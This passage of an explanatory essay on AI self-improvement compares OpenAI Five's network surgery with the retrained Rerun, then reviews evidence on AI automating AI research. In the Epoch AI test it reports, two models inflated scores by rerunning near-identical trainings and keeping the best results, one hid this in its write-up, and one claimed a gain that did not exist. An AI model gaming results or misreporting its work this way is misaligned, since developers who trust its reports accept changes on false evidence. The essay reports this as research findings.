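Surgery was also poor at removing things. Inputs the network no longer needed stayed in place with constant values. One group of 128 numbers was left over from an abandoned experiment, and a team member later found that setting them all to zero made the system win about 55 percent of its games against the unaltered version. Training had not corrected the fault, probably because zeroing the numbers hardly affected the reward, which depended on more than winning.

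On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions by two games to none. The developers then trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the game and with the final design. (A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day.)

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the project | 10 months | 2 months |
| Surgeries | More than 20 | None |
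| Computing power for training, in petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 | 150 ± 5 |
| Result | Beat the world champions | Won more than 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

Rerun used about a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI Five did, and was still improving when the developers stopped training it. OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower level of skill.

This does not mean that surgery was a mistake, because Rerun depended on a design, training methods and a game environment that the developers had worked out during the first run. Restarting after each of twenty surgeries, at two months each time, would have taken 40 months and about 3,000 petaflop/s-days, although in practice they would have made fewer changes. Rerun also followed a simpler schedule of training settings, so nobody knows how much of the difference came from surgery.

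Building a system up gradually can avoid problems that a fresh start creates. Rerun's skill fell as it began to use the Divine Rapier, an item that falls to the ground when its owner dies and that an opponent can then pick up. Rerun kept improving only when the developers removed the item from the shop. The original system had no such trouble, and Berner and colleagues think this is because it encountered the item later in its training, after learning to value the team's reward over each hero's own.

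A series of successful small steps can end in a system that one trained from scratch would easily beat, so a developer who insists on modifying the same network may fall behind one who is willing to restart. But a restart discards whatever was preserved in the old weights. This was harmless in Dota 2, where the reward stayed almost the same throughout and anyone could see which system won. A developer who restarts a general-purpose AI can reuse the old training data and tests, but has to establish the new system's goals again.

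### Whether AI can make the improvements itself

People chose every surgery on OpenAI Five. In recursive self-improvement, the AI would have to find such changes itself, including the occasional large one.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test at Epoch AI in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published and neither model had seen. In the published technique, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access.

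Sol's method seemed to achieve 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training. Correcting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15 percent. The method also seemed to be copied from existing ones. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although the model claimed it did.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Their notes show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Sol's write-up did not mention the repeated runs, so a developer who relied on it would have accepted a change on false evidence.

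Two newer models did not fully match the published technique, even though they had probably seen it during training. GPT-6 Astra came closest by rebuilding part of the technique, while Fable 5.1 tried it but gave up after several failed experiments. AI systems therefore seem to be limited by their ability to carry out good ideas as well as their ability to come up with them. The test covers only one innovation. Owen and Bye also note that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier, so the result may not hold for long.

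AI systems do better when they can measure success quickly. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that contributors to the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, credited AI systems with helping on four recent improvements. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes easily verified tasks from open-ended ones. For now, AI is better at finding small, measurable improvements than at inventing new methods. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* reported in November 2026 that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, so they are still involved at the stage where a redesign would begin.

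In *Lossy self-improvement*, the researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) doubts that automation will lead to runaway progress. Lambert writes that recursive self-improvement requires AI to keep producing better AI without outside help, each version to bring larger gains than the last, and nothing to slow the process down. He expects friction to undermine all three. Agents are good at improving one score at a time, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that in the later stages of training, more than 90 percent of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without making the model worse at other things.

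Lambert expects progress to be closer to a straight line than an exponential curve. In Christiano's example, ten gains of 30 percent compounded to make the system more than 13 times as good. If each round instead added 30 percent of the original level, ten rounds would make it four times as good. Lambert expects each round to lose some efficiency, not some of the system's goals. Such losses would give developers more time for each check but would not make the checks more accurate.

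Newer evidence, however, suggests that progress could accelerate further. Mowshowitz reported that METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic found no clear bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent this. That evidence comes from one company, and METR's estimate of the pace is for well-specified tasks, which Lambert expects AI to master first.
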